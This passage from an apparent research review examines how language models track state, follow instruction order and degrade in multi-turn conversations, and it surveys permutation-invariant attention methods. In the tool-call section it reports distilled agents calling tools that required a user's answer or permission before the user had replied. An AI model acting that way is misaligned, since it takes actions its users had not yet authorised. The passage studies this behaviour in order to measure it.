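*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts these tasks into four levels by the kind of update. The levels correspond to ways of changing a variable in a computer program.

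| Kind of update | Example | What determines the final value of x |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning once | x = 4, never changed | That assignment |
| Overwriting | x = 4, later x = 2 | The latest assignment |
| Changing a variable by its own value | x = x + 5 | Every change since x last received a fixed value |
| Copying or swapping variables | x and y trade values | Changes to other variables too |

When each step overwrites x, a model can find the latest assignment and ignore the rest of the text. But a mistake at almost any step in a long series of swaps can change the answer. Real programs include both extremes. In a collection of short Python functions, the researchers counted the steps at which changing a variable could affect the output, and the counts clustered at very high and very low values.

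### A limit on models with a fixed number of layers

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, argue that transformers and common state space models can't track every kind of state. They measure difficulty using circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates that have to work one after another. TC⁰ is a class of problems that circuits can solve with the same depth however long the input is. NC¹ is a class for which the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so that each doubling of the input adds a fixed number of gates to the chain. The argument has four premises:

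1. Many practical tasks include the problem of working out where five objects end up after a series of rearrangements. Examples are following trades in a story, running program code, and tracking chess pieces when each move gives only a starting and a finishing square.
2. This problem is among the hardest in NC¹, in the sense that constant-depth circuits for it would yield constant-depth circuits for every problem in the class.
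3. Transformers and state space models such as S4 and Mamba can only solve problems in TC⁰. This assumes a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.
4. Some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰. This is a widely held conjecture, not a theorem.

It follows that none of these models can solve the five-object problem for sequences of every length.

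Earlier work had established the third premise for transformers, and Merrill and colleagues extended it to state space models. In these models, each layer updates its state by

h(t) = A(t)·h(t−1) + B(t)·x(t),

so an early token's contribution to the final state passes through the product of all the later A's. In S4, every A is the same, and the product is a power of one table of numbers. In Mamba, each A only scales the entries of the state separately, so the product reduces to multiplying ordinary numbers. Circuits of constant depth can do both. Scaling factors also commute, since multiplying by 0.5 and then by 0.9 gives the same result as the reverse, whereas swaps do not.

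The conclusion is about sequences of unlimited length, so a model with enough layers can still be right about every short sequence. The theorem also doesn't apply to the game with three cups, because the problem only becomes this hard with five objects. A light switch is even simpler. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so a model only needs to track whether their number is odd or even, and that problem is in TC⁰. The way a task is written matters too. Standard chess notation, which also names the piece, may make the board easier to track.

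Merrill and colleagues also trained models on three tasks, each with 60 possible updates. The first used rearrangements of five objects, where order matters. Order also matters in the second, but that problem is in TC⁰. The third was addition modulo 60, where order makes no difference. An ordinary recurrent network learned all three with a single layer at every sequence length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences in the two tasks where order matters.

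The conjecture about circuits can't explain the failure on the easier of those two tasks. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the models may be unable to solve some problems in TC⁰, or that training may not find a solution that exists.

### What written reasoning changes

The theoretical limit applies to a single pass through the layers, so *M²RNN* (2026) states it for transformers that do not use written reasoning. A model that writes down an intermediate result can read it in later passes. For example, after the first swap it can write "ball in place 2", and then it needs only that line and the next instruction to apply the next swap. The number of steps it can perform in sequence grows with the amount it writes.

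The written text has to contain everything the next step needs. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with two ways of recording a chain of operations. In the complete version, each line gives the current data and the operations still to do. The reduced version leaves out the remaining operations and the input to each step, so a line no longer holds the full state.

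A model can still make errors even with a complete record. If it updates the state correctly 99.9% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 updates without an error.

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that written reasoning helped in practice. GPT-3.5, Mixtral and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 became much less accurate once the tracking depth reached two. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 remained reasonably accurate at greater depths, especially with written reasoning.

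### Recurrent models that can represent a swap

Merrill and colleagues propose two changes to state space models. One applies a nonlinear function at every update of the state, which produces an ordinary recurrent network but makes training harder to run in parallel. The other lets each token determine a full matrix A(t), which can mix the entries of the state as well as scale them.

The delta rule used in some linear-attention models allows a limited form of this mixing, with A(t) = I − β·k·kᵀ. Take a state with two entries and the key k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, the update replaces both entries with their average, so (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5), which loses the ball's location. With β = 2, the update swaps them, so (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The original design keeps β between 0 and 1. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) explains that a wider range lets the update reverse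 the sign of part of the state, which makes it possible to combine permutations.

Moving each of three cups one place to the right takes two swaps. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes DeltaProduct, a variant that improves state tracking by making several updates per token.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) used the wider range in a 7-billion-parameter hybrid model in which three of every four layers are recurrent. They note that the hybrids Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 do not use it.

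*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested whether models learn what their architecture allows. The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. Transformers didn't fully learn sequences with swaps, even at the training lengths. Recurrent models with the wider range handled swaps up to about ten times the training length, while those with the narrower range began to fail just beyond it. Both recurrent versions generalized perfectly on the three easier kinds of update. The narrower range's success with variables that change by their own value was unexpected, because earlier theory suggested that this range would not be enough. The paper shows that rounding in the computer's arithmetic can make up for part of the limitation.

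Olmo Hybrid's architecture allows it to track swaps, but its training on ordinary text evidently didn't teach it to. Olmo Hybrid and the comparable transformer, Olmo 3, both performed at chance on the swap problems at every length, and they reached only about 90% on overwriting. These are best-case figures, since the researchers wrote each problem in six formats and reported the best result.

The researchers also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well when variables received fixed values, including when later values overwrote earlier ones. On the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance as inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Few people give a model instructions that long, so these results are weak evidence of how models handle a request with a dozen steps. An agent that can run code could also use a short program to apply the updates.

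### Chains of instructions in one prompt

In *Improving Cross-Task Generalization with Step-by-Step Instructions*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained language models with procedures of five or six steps for completing a task. Shuffling the steps lowered performance, which is early evidence that models use the order of written steps. The shuffled procedures were no longer correct, so the drop is not a fault in the models.

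*The SIFo Benchmark* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tests models on prompts in which each instruction depends on the one before. In one task, a user changes a system's password and later gives commands that the model should carry out only if they include the current password. Because of this dependence, the researchers could judge a chain of two to six instructions by its final answer. The table shows the percentage of chains that each of three models completed correctly.

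| Task | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a text | 42.5 | 34.0 | 18.0 |
| Answering questions and revising the text | 37.5 | 43.5 | 39.0 |
| Mathematics | 91.5 | 92.5 | 87.0 |
| Following security rules | 77.0 | 82.0 | 72.5 |

Accuracy fell at later steps, but an early mistake usually makes later answers wrong, so the drop doesn't show that the models confused the order. Many models also failed at the editing itself, often on the first or second instruction.

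Individual errors are better evidence that models confuse steps. When the first instruction was to delete the word "the", Llama 3 70B also deleted "film", which appeared only in the second instruction. In another chain, a model told to change a password to "cosmos2024" instead changed an item in a list of exhibits to "cosmos".

The written order and the order of execution were the same in every chain, so the benchmark can't show what happens when they differ. The models are also several generations old.

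### Following jumps through a list

Jaffe, Reicin and Choi (2026), in *RIFT*, had models answer questions in a different order from the one in which they were listed. They gave six open models quiz questions adapted from the television show *Jeopardy!*, either singly or in a numbered list. Each question in the list ended with an instruction such as "Now Answer Question Number 3". In one version of the list, these instructions always led to the next question. In the other, they jumped ahead by a fixed number of places and wrapped around at the end, so with five questions and jumps of two, the order would be 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Both versions used the same questions, and the model had to give its answers as one list in the required order.

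| Model | Single questions | List in written order | List with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8 | 55.1 | 13.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 80.5 | 51.9 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned version | 75.3 | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 67.1 | 34.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned version | 55.7 | 27.2 | 1.8 |

The figures are average accuracy in percent. The models answered most of the questions correctly when asked them one at a time, so lack of knowledge can't explain the low scores with jumps.

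The answers do not depend on one another, so the models had no changing facts to track, only their place in the sequence and which questions they had answered. The jumps also required them to search the list for each new question number. When the questions were in written order, a model could continue down the list without using the navigation instructions. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects both any tendency to follow the written order and the difficulty of making many searches. A person working from a printed list would probably also lose their place more often with jumps.

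The lists contained 10 to 300 questions, averaging 155. Their length alone was enough to cause large losses, since gpt-oss-120b lost 30 points even when answering in written order. The scoring compared each answer with the one expected at that place in the output, so skipping one question could make every later answer count as wrong. A model that skipped the twentieth of 155 questions and answered the rest correctly would score about 12%. Jaffe and colleagues found that 33% to 60% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, answered a different question in the list.

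With jumps, nearly all of a model's correct answers were among its first 20 or so. On longer lists, some models went back to questions they had already answered, wrongly treated the task as finished, and stopped. The instructions probably made such errors more likely, because they told the models never to analyze the task, not to second-guess themselves, and to output only the list of answers. The reasoning versions could still write intermediate text before the list, and they did better with jumps than the instruction-tuned versions of the same size. Writing each question's number beside its answer might have helped the models keep their place, and it would have let the researchers separate misplaced answers from wrong ones.

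In the experiment by Jaffe and colleagues, six models could not reliably follow long chains of jumps under these conditions. The researchers conclude that sensitivity to structure is a fundamental limitation of current architectures. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because all six models are transformers from two developers, and better training might fix the problem without a new architecture. The experiment also didn't test how often the models would fail on an instruction like "double the number after adding 3 to it", where only two steps are out of written order.

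### Tool calls in a required order

Agents face a different version of the problem, because their steps can change files, bookings and customer orders. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns written manuals into automatic checks on an agent's tool calls. In one task from an airline safety manual, a passenger keeps shouting and refuses to stow a bag. The agent has to notify the pilot before trying to calm the passenger or coordinating the incident report, and it has to classify the misconduct before coordinating the report. Five of the 24 possible orders of these four calls satisfy all the rules.

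The researchers ran six models five times on each of 285 tasks and sorted the 10,895 failed checks by cause.

| Cause of the failure | Share of failed checks |
|---|---|
| A required call was missing | 58% |
| A forbidden call occurred | 20% |
| A call that an ordering rule referred to was missing | 18% |
| The calls occurred in the wrong order | 2% |
| No permitted alternative occurred | 1% |

So the agents seldom made all the right calls in the wrong order. But they acted too soon more often than the 2% figure suggests. If a manual requires an inventory check before a purchase and the agent skips the check, the table lists this as a missing call, even though the agent also bought something before it was allowed to. The 2% figure also depends on how many ordering rules the tasks contain, so it is not the rate at which agents break those rules.

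In one retail task, a customer wanted to exchange an item. Qwen3.6, with 36 billion parameters, looked up the customer, the order and both items. The lookups showed that the order could no longer be changed, and the model correctly left it unchanged in all five runs. Two smaller models, Qwen3 and Gemma 4, looked up the order, immediately tried to change it, and failed every time.

Anand and colleagues also measured how often an agent used a tool that changes something before any tool that only reads information. Qwen3.6 never did so in the airline and retail tasks, where it performed best. In the cabin-safety tasks, the rates for five models ranged from 35% to 66%. This measure misses cases like the failed exchanges, because both smaller models had looked up the order first. It can also count a correct action as premature if the manual doesn't require a lookup. Most of the models were small,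 and stronger ones may skip fewer steps.

Training can make order errors more common. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) examined agents trained by distillation from a teacher model. In some turns, an agent asked the user for information and called a tool without waiting for the reply. After distillation, about 88% of the detected turns that combined a question with a tool call included a call that needed the missing answer or permission. These errors appeared in 98 of 100 tasks, while the original model made them in four of 800 runs. An AI system identified the errors, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 118 of 120 tool calls.

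An AI judge can also fail to detect a missing step. In one case from *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), an agent called a budgeting tool without the spending trend that the tool needed as input. Given a reference answer containing two calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the sequence full marks, explaining that the calls were independent and could run in any order. Without the reference answer, it identified that no earlier step had produced the trend. This is a single example, but it is a reason to check dependencies with a program where possible.

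An agent that follows every dependency can still act on wrong information about the current state if a tool's response is unreliable. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that responses can be missing, delayed or inconsistent with what happened. In the file task, the mail server might send the report but fail to return a confirmation. An agent that treats the missing confirmation as a failure would send Maria a second copy.

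## Instructions spread over the turns of a conversation

When instructions arrive over several messages, the model answers between them, and the software adds each answer to the next input. Just before the third reply, the input is

(u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃),

where the u's are the user's messages and the a's are the model's replies. If the user sends u₂ before u₁, the model's first reply responds to a different message and will probably be different. The later input then contains different text as well as a different order, so reordering a conversation is more than a permutation of fixed parts.

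A conversation is path dependent if the same requirements can lead to different final results depending on the route the conversation took. The route includes the order and number of messages, the model's replies, and any changes the user suggested and then dropped.

Suppose a user wants a two-night trip for two that includes a concert and costs at most $600. The train costs $200 and the concert tickets $80. In one dialogue, the user gives the limit first. The assistant picks a hotel at $150 a night, which brings the total to $500, and later adds the concert, for $580. In the other dialogue, the user gives the limit last. By then the assistant has picked a hotel at $200 a night, and the plan costs $680 with the concert. To get down to $600, it keeps the hotel and drops the concert. The user stated the same requirements in both dialogues, but the second plan fails to meet them all because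 the assistant dropped the concert the user had asked for instead of changing the hotel it had guessed at.

Path dependence is not always a fault. Two different plans might both meet every requirement, and a user who objects only to a plan's price may be happy with the rest of it. Order is supposed to matter when a later message contradicts an earlier one.

### One message compared with many

The best-known study of instructions spread over a conversation is *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, in which Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into small pieces. They split one math problem into five pieces, starting with the question of how long before Jay was ready for a snowball fight. The others contained facts, such as that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The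 researchers tested 15 models on six tasks and ran each instruction ten times.

Scores were 39% lower on average in conversation than with the original instruction. This is a relative drop, so a score of 80 would fall to about 49. In a control condition, the models received all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list and kept 95.1% of their original score. The rewording therefore explains little of the loss. The table shows the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study.

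| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Querying a database | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calling tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Describing a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarizing documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Splitting a task over several messages does little harm when later messages don't affect earlier work. In an additional test, two models translated a German document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when it arrived whole. A model can translate most sentences without seeing the later ones, but a new condition in a programming task may require changes throughout the program.

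### Lost ability and lost consistency

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into a fall in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores for each instruction, which is close to the best run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points, so Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to reduced consistency.

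This division is less informative than it looks for the four tasks scored as right or wrong. If a model solves an instruction in only three of ten runs, its 90th percentile score is still 100, the same as for a model that succeeds every time. A fall in the success rate from 100% to 30% would therefore count entirely as lost consistency. The results show that the models could often still reach the right answer, but a person who asks only once depends on the success rate.

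At temperature 0, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points with the original instruction but still about 30 in conversation, even when the simulated user was also at temperature 0. Small variations remain at this setting, and they can grow because each reply becomes part of every later input.

### Timing and order

The study varies when information arrives but does not compare the same conversation in two fixed orders. The first piece of each instruction always states the overall aim, and the simulated user then chooses whichever remaining piece best fits the conversation. Laban and colleagues wrote the remaining pieces so that their order would not matter. To check this, they shuffled the pieces within a single message and kept only instructions on which performance stayed at or above 80% of the original level.

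Most of the drop remains when the pieces of the instruction arrive in a sensible order. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put the pieces in a logical sequence, and GPT-4o mini averaged 53.6% on code, databases, tool calls and mathematics, compared with 50.4% in the original study. With the full instruction, it scored about 87% in both studies. The studies differ in other ways, so the difference of 3 points is only a rough estimate of the effect of order.

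### Early answers as later input

Laban and colleagues found that models often attempted a full answer before they had the necessary information. On code and mathematics, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and models may wait longer on problems they are more likely to solve anyway. Answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even correct programs were 27% longer in conversation than when the model had the full instruction from the start, which suggests that models tend to patch an old answer instead of starting again.

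Models may also imitate their earlier replies. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that a model writing a reply paid unusually strong attention to tokens at about the same position in its previous replies. As the conversation grew, total attention to those replies increased, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. Across eight simulated environments, including a maze and a shopping site, Qwen3-8B had an average score of 54.4 with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds.

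Cutting the history also removes old observations and shortens the input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation. Still, imitation might contribute to the decline in compliance that McMillan observed within coding sessions, because each function without the required comment becomes an example for the next one.

### A mismatch between what users mean and what models infer

Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation. They consider an early guess reasonable, because training rewards models for being helpful and discourages evasive replies. In their view, the problem is that users leave things out and the model fills the gaps with what an average user would want. They write the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, as

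P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) · P(I | C),

where I ranges over the things the user might intend. P(R | I) reflects how well the model does the task once the intention is clear, and P(I | C) reflects how well it infers the intention. They argue that conversation mainly harms the inference, and that larger models or better training alone can't repair it because the missing information isn't in the conversation.

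Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant. The mediator follows general rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with successful one-message versions of the same tasks. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% with full instructions in one message, 48.5% when they were spread over a conversation, and 72.6% when the mediator was added. Two other models improved by 20 and 21 points with the mediator. A memory system that retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o mini's average only from 53.6% to 56.5%, so forgetting is probably not the main cause of the lower scores in conversation.

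These results fit the explanation based on early answers equally well, because the assistant receives only the rewritten request, so the mediator also removes the assistant's earlier answers from its input. By the last message, the simulated user had normally supplied all the information. When models received the same pieces in one message, they inferred the intention almost as well as from the original instruction. The loss therefore seems to come mainly from the replies in between, or from how models treat separate messages. Liu and colleagues' explanation may apply better to real users, who sometimes never state a requirement.

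### Training a model to recover

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) suggests that training alone can close the gap. The researchers trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, the models learned from examples to hold off answering, or ask for a missing detail, until they had enough information. In the second, each model acted as both teacher and student. The teacher saw all the pieces in one message, while the student saw the conversation, including its own replies. Training moved the student's token probabilities for the final answer toward the teacher's.

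On mathematics, the trained models' accuracy in conversation reached 92% to 100% of their original one-message accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7% in conversation, compared with 71.5% before training when all the pieces came in one message. The first stage of training, which taught it to wait, raised its accuracy to 55.6%, about 40% of the total gain. With a little extra training, the models also recovered most of their losses on database and tool-call tasks.

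The models already had the ability to solve these problems, and training got them to use it without any information about a particular user. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim about training, at least for this benchmark. But the benchmark favors a model that waits, because the simulated user eventually supplies every detail and never changes any. A real user may prefer getting a provisional answer to being asked another question. After training, the smallest model's accuracy with all the pieces in one message also fell from 60.2% to 52.6%.

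### Changes that the user rejects

More recent models still have the problem. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Spreading a task over several messages lowered average accuracy from 91.7% to 55.4%. The loss depended strongly on the task. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 96% to 93% on code but from 94% to 43% on database queries.

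Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on database queries in conversation, although they differ considerably in ability. The similar scores suggest that something about the test, such as the exact form of answer it requires, accounts for part of the loss. Some of the remaining queries can be solved, since additional training raised one of these models, a version of Gemma 4, from 42% to 64%.

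The same study tested path dependence by adding two user messages to each conversation. In one example, a user who is buying four bags suggests buying two, then decides to stay with four. The table shows average accuracy across the eight models.

| Addition to the conversation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4 |
| Two questions that clarify a requirement | 51.0 |
| A change that the user proposes and rejects | 47.4 |
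| A change that the user proposes and accepts | 49.9 |

The first three versions have the same final requirements and the same correct answer, so the drop of 8 points after a rejected change is unwarranted path dependence. About half of that drop also occurred when the user only asked for clarification. When a rejected change caused a new error, the answer contained the rejected content in about 60% of cases. The drop was larger after repeated changes. In four of the models, four rounds of proposing and rejecting a change lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 8 points for four rounds of clarification.

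However, a rejected change also lowered accuracy by 7.5 points when the whole task was in one message, so the model's intermediate replies can't be the only reason that rejected changes lower accuracy.

### Reordering the turns

Few experiments keep the information fixed and change only the order in which it arrives. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) come close in *Clarification Is Not Correction*. In one of their examples, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", which could mean a board meeting, and then explains that it is an engineering review of a failed launch. They tested two Gemini models on 290 writing, planning and coding tasks, putting either the clarification or the ambiguous request first. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks with the clarification first and 42.8% with the ambiguous request first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 55.4% and 45.7%.

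Lin and colleagues don't rule out recency bias as an explanation, but a preference for recent text should have helped when the ambiguous request came first, because the clarification was then closer to the answer. The result fits either an early commitment to the wrong interpretation or a primacy bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers, so the finding needs confirmation with other models and human graders.

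When Zeng and colleagues had the user add one rule per message, the order effect was much larger, at 26 points for Llama-3-8B. Paruchuri and colleagues shuffled the turns of artificial dialogues, and two Gemini models changed 8.5% to 18.5% of their answers. Some of those changes are probably run-to-run variation. The researchers moved the result to an appendix, partly because their dialogue tests used different scoring methods.

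Order seems to matter less for the tone of a personal conversation. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) varied how simulated users revealed personal information and measured behavior such as whether a model accepted or challenged the user's view. The models' behavior depended more on how much sensitive information the user had shared than on the order in which they shared it.

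Very small models provide the most dramatic examples. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, showed that GPT-2's answers to questions about vaccines or self-harm could switch between acceptable and harmful depending on earlier exchanges about the shape of the Earth, including the order of those exchanges. They represent each earlier statement as a list of numbers Pᵢ, and the good and bad kinds of answer as B and D. When B·D is greater than B·B, their formula predicts that the output turns bad after

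n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D)·exp(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B)·exp(B·B/T)]

good outputs, rounded up, where T is a scaling constant and a negative result means immediately. An earlier statement that resembles the bad answer more than the good one makes the sum smaller, so the switch comes sooner.

The formula adds up the contributions of the earlier statements, so the n* it gives doesn't depend on their order. It can explain why their content matters, but the effect of order must come from something the formula leaves out, such as position encodings or the causal mask. The six models that Johnson and Huo tested have only 124 to 410 million parameters. They argue that the mechanism also applies to larger models because another group's tests of ChatGPT-4o showed similar patterns. That group sent each of 60 prompts 20 times, so its tests provide no evidence about the effect of order in a conversation.

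For coding agents, the closest test is *SpecPath* (2026), which gave 14 agent configurations the same final software requirements through different histories of revisions. Average accuracy hardly changed. But in 35 of the 100 cases where an agent succeeded when given the requirements directly, it failed with at least one equivalent history. Chance could produce many such failures, because an agent that passes 90% of the time regardless of the history would fail at least once in four attempts 34% of the time. As with flip rates, rerunning the direct version an equal number of times would show how many of the 35 failures are due to the history.

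## Ways to reduce order dependence, and what they cost

To remove unwarranted order dependence, a developer must first decide which parts of a prompt form a set and which form a sequence. Suppose the prompt for a bank's support agent lists two steps, "Check the caller's identity" and "Read out the balance". If the developer marks them as a set and makes the model permutation invariant over it, the agent behaves the same whichever step is listed first. The prompt then no longer tells the agent to check identity first, which is what protects the customer. The instruction "Read out the balance only after checking the caller's identity" is safer because it states the required order in words.

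Some lists mix items that can be reordered with items that can't. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, give the example of the exam option "None of the above". They ran an ordinary model and an invariant version of it on each question and took the more confident answer, after adding a bonus to the ordinary model's confidence. On the MMLU exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 65.7% accuracy with this method, about the same as the ordinary model, compared with 62.8% for the invariant version alone. But reversing the options lowered the combined system's accuracy by 3.4 points and the ordinary model's by 3.5, so the combination also brought back most of the order dependence. A developer could instead mark only the other options as a set and keep "None of the above" in the fixed text after them.

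### Shared positions and blocked attention

Set-Based Prompting, a method from McIlroy-Young and colleagues, hides the order of chosen parts of a prompt from the model without retraining it. It starts every part at the same position number, and the text after the parts continues from the end of the longest one. It also stops tokens in one part from drawing on any other part, though they can still draw on the text before the parts and on earlier tokens in their own part. The table shows this for the prompt "Pick one: red apple, ripe green pear. Answer", with the two fruits as the parts and each word as one token.

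| Word | Ordinary position | Shared position | Other words it can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1 | 1 | none |
| one | 2 | 2 | Pick |
| red | 3 | 3 | Pick, one |
| apple | 4 | 4 | Pick, one, red |
| ripe | 5 | 3 | Pick, one |
| green | 6 | 4 | Pick, one, ripe |
| pear | 7 | 5 | Pick, one, ripe, green |
| Answer | 8 | 6 | all of them |

If the fruits swap places, every word keeps its shared position and the same set of visible words, so its representation after the first layer is the same. "Answer" takes a weighted sum over the same words with the same weights, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The same argument applies to every later layer, so the output can't change.

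The guarantee fails if the parts are numbered, because the numbers reveal the order. It also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different total. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads text and images, on 75 questions, each with its four options in all 24 orders. The ordinary model gave the same answer in every order on 49% of questions. With shared positions and blocked attention, the figure was 93% in 16-bit arithmetic and 100% in 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower.

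The loss of accuracy varies widely. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the answer options on MMLU. For the Llama 2 models, Set-Based Prompting did at least as well as a typical order, but for Llama 3 it did as badly as the worst one. Yoon and colleagues found much larger losses with Llama-3.1-8B, whose average on MMLU fell from 65.5% to 31.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When the model had to find an answer among retrieved passages, its accuracy with Set-Based Prompting was 42.5% with 10 passages and 14.1% with 30, while the ordinary model stayed above 50% both times.

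McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that hiding the order of a prompt's parts can hurt performance because the parts can't use information from one another, the model does less computation, and it sees several tokens at the same position, which never happened in training. With ten documents, hiding the order only within small groups worked better than hiding it across all ten, which fits these explanations.

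Training can remove much of the downside. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) also let the text before the parts attend to the text after it, and then trained the modified model. They explain that shared positions aren't enough if every token can attend to every other, because the model can't distinguish "Paris is great, London is awful" from "Paris is awful, London is great", which have the same words at the same positions. Blocking attention between the two statements keeps each adjective with its city.

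On a set of school science questions, Egressy and Stühmer's version of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, answered 65.0% correctly regardless of order. An ordinary version with similar training averaged 56.3% but got only 26.9% right in every order. Egressy and Stühmer trained a separate model for each set of questions, so these results are weaker evidence about general-purpose assistants.

The best recent result is in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026). A decision model reads a request and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, for example to choose an agent's next tool. Liu, Go and colleagues tested tree attention, a close relative of Set-Based Prompting, on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 67.9% for the ordinary model, 66.8% when they added tree attention after training, and 67.9% when they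 trained the model with it.

One of the seven tasks had 151 options, so a large number of parts doesn't always cause a collapse. This method may suit decision models because their options are short and the model scores each one directly, whereas a passage of evidence is longer and its meaning may depend on other passages.

All these methods change the model's attention mask and position numbers. A developer can do this with downloadable weights, but not through a commercial service that accepts only text.

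### Letting the parts draw on one another

Blocking attention between parts of the input is a poor choice when the task is to compare them. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces PINE, a method that lets documents attend to one another in both directions. PINE keeps the usual left-to-right order within each document and needs no training.

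Attention in both directions still requires position numbers, which PINE derives from content. When computing attention from document A, PINE treats A as the last document in the list. It calculates how strongly A attends to each of the others without position encoding, then places the most relevant ones nearest to A. It repeats this process to make a separate arrangement for document B, for document C, and for every token after the documents. None of these calculations uses the original order, so the output can't depend on it. Text before the documents still can't attend to them, so a question placed there has the same disadvantage as before.

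Wang and colleagues tested PINE on choosing the better of two answers to reasoning problems. Llama-3-8B scored 65.3% with the answers in random order and 73.4% with PINE. An earlier method that used shared positions and blocked attention scored 56.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 8-point gain over the ordinary model is doubtful, however. The ordinary model scored 80.3% when the better answer always came first and 66.0% when it always came second. With a random order it should score about 73%, midway between the two, and PINE does no better. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the same calculation leaves a gain of about 3.5 points.

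With PINE, Llama-3-70B scored 1.2 points above its ordinary average when answering questions from 10 retrieved documents and 2.0 points below it with 20. PINE took about twice as long as ordinary processing for pairs of answers and eight times as long for 20 documents, though Wang and colleagues had not optimized their program.

PINE's guarantee can also fail in practice. Yoon and colleagues found that rounding gave many passages identical relevance scores, leaving an average of only 17.3 distinct scores for 30 passages. The original order could then decide the ties. Their method, RoToR, sorts the passages once, for instance alphabetically, and arranges them in a circle. When the model processes a passage, it attends to the others as if that passage came last in the circle. With 30 passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 59% with RoToR and 54% with PINE, and RoToR took 43% less time.

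Cheng and colleagues compared blocked and two-way attention by treating a picture and a question about it as the two parts. On one set of questions, a small Qwen model averaged 56.5% with blocked attention and 79.9% with two-way attention, close to the 79.3% it normally scores. Answering the question requires the picture, so blocking attention between them removes information the task needs.

Across three models and eight tasks, the unmodified models answered an average of 53.3% of questions correctly in every order. The changes to positions and attention raised this to 62.5%, and training the modified models to imitate the unmodified ones on about 1,600 questions raised it further to 65.6%.

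### Averaging and voting over orders

A developer without access to the model's internals can ask the same question with the items in several orders and combine the answers. A vote over every order is permutation invariant if the tie-breaking rule doesn't depend on order. This takes 24 calls for four items and 120 for five.

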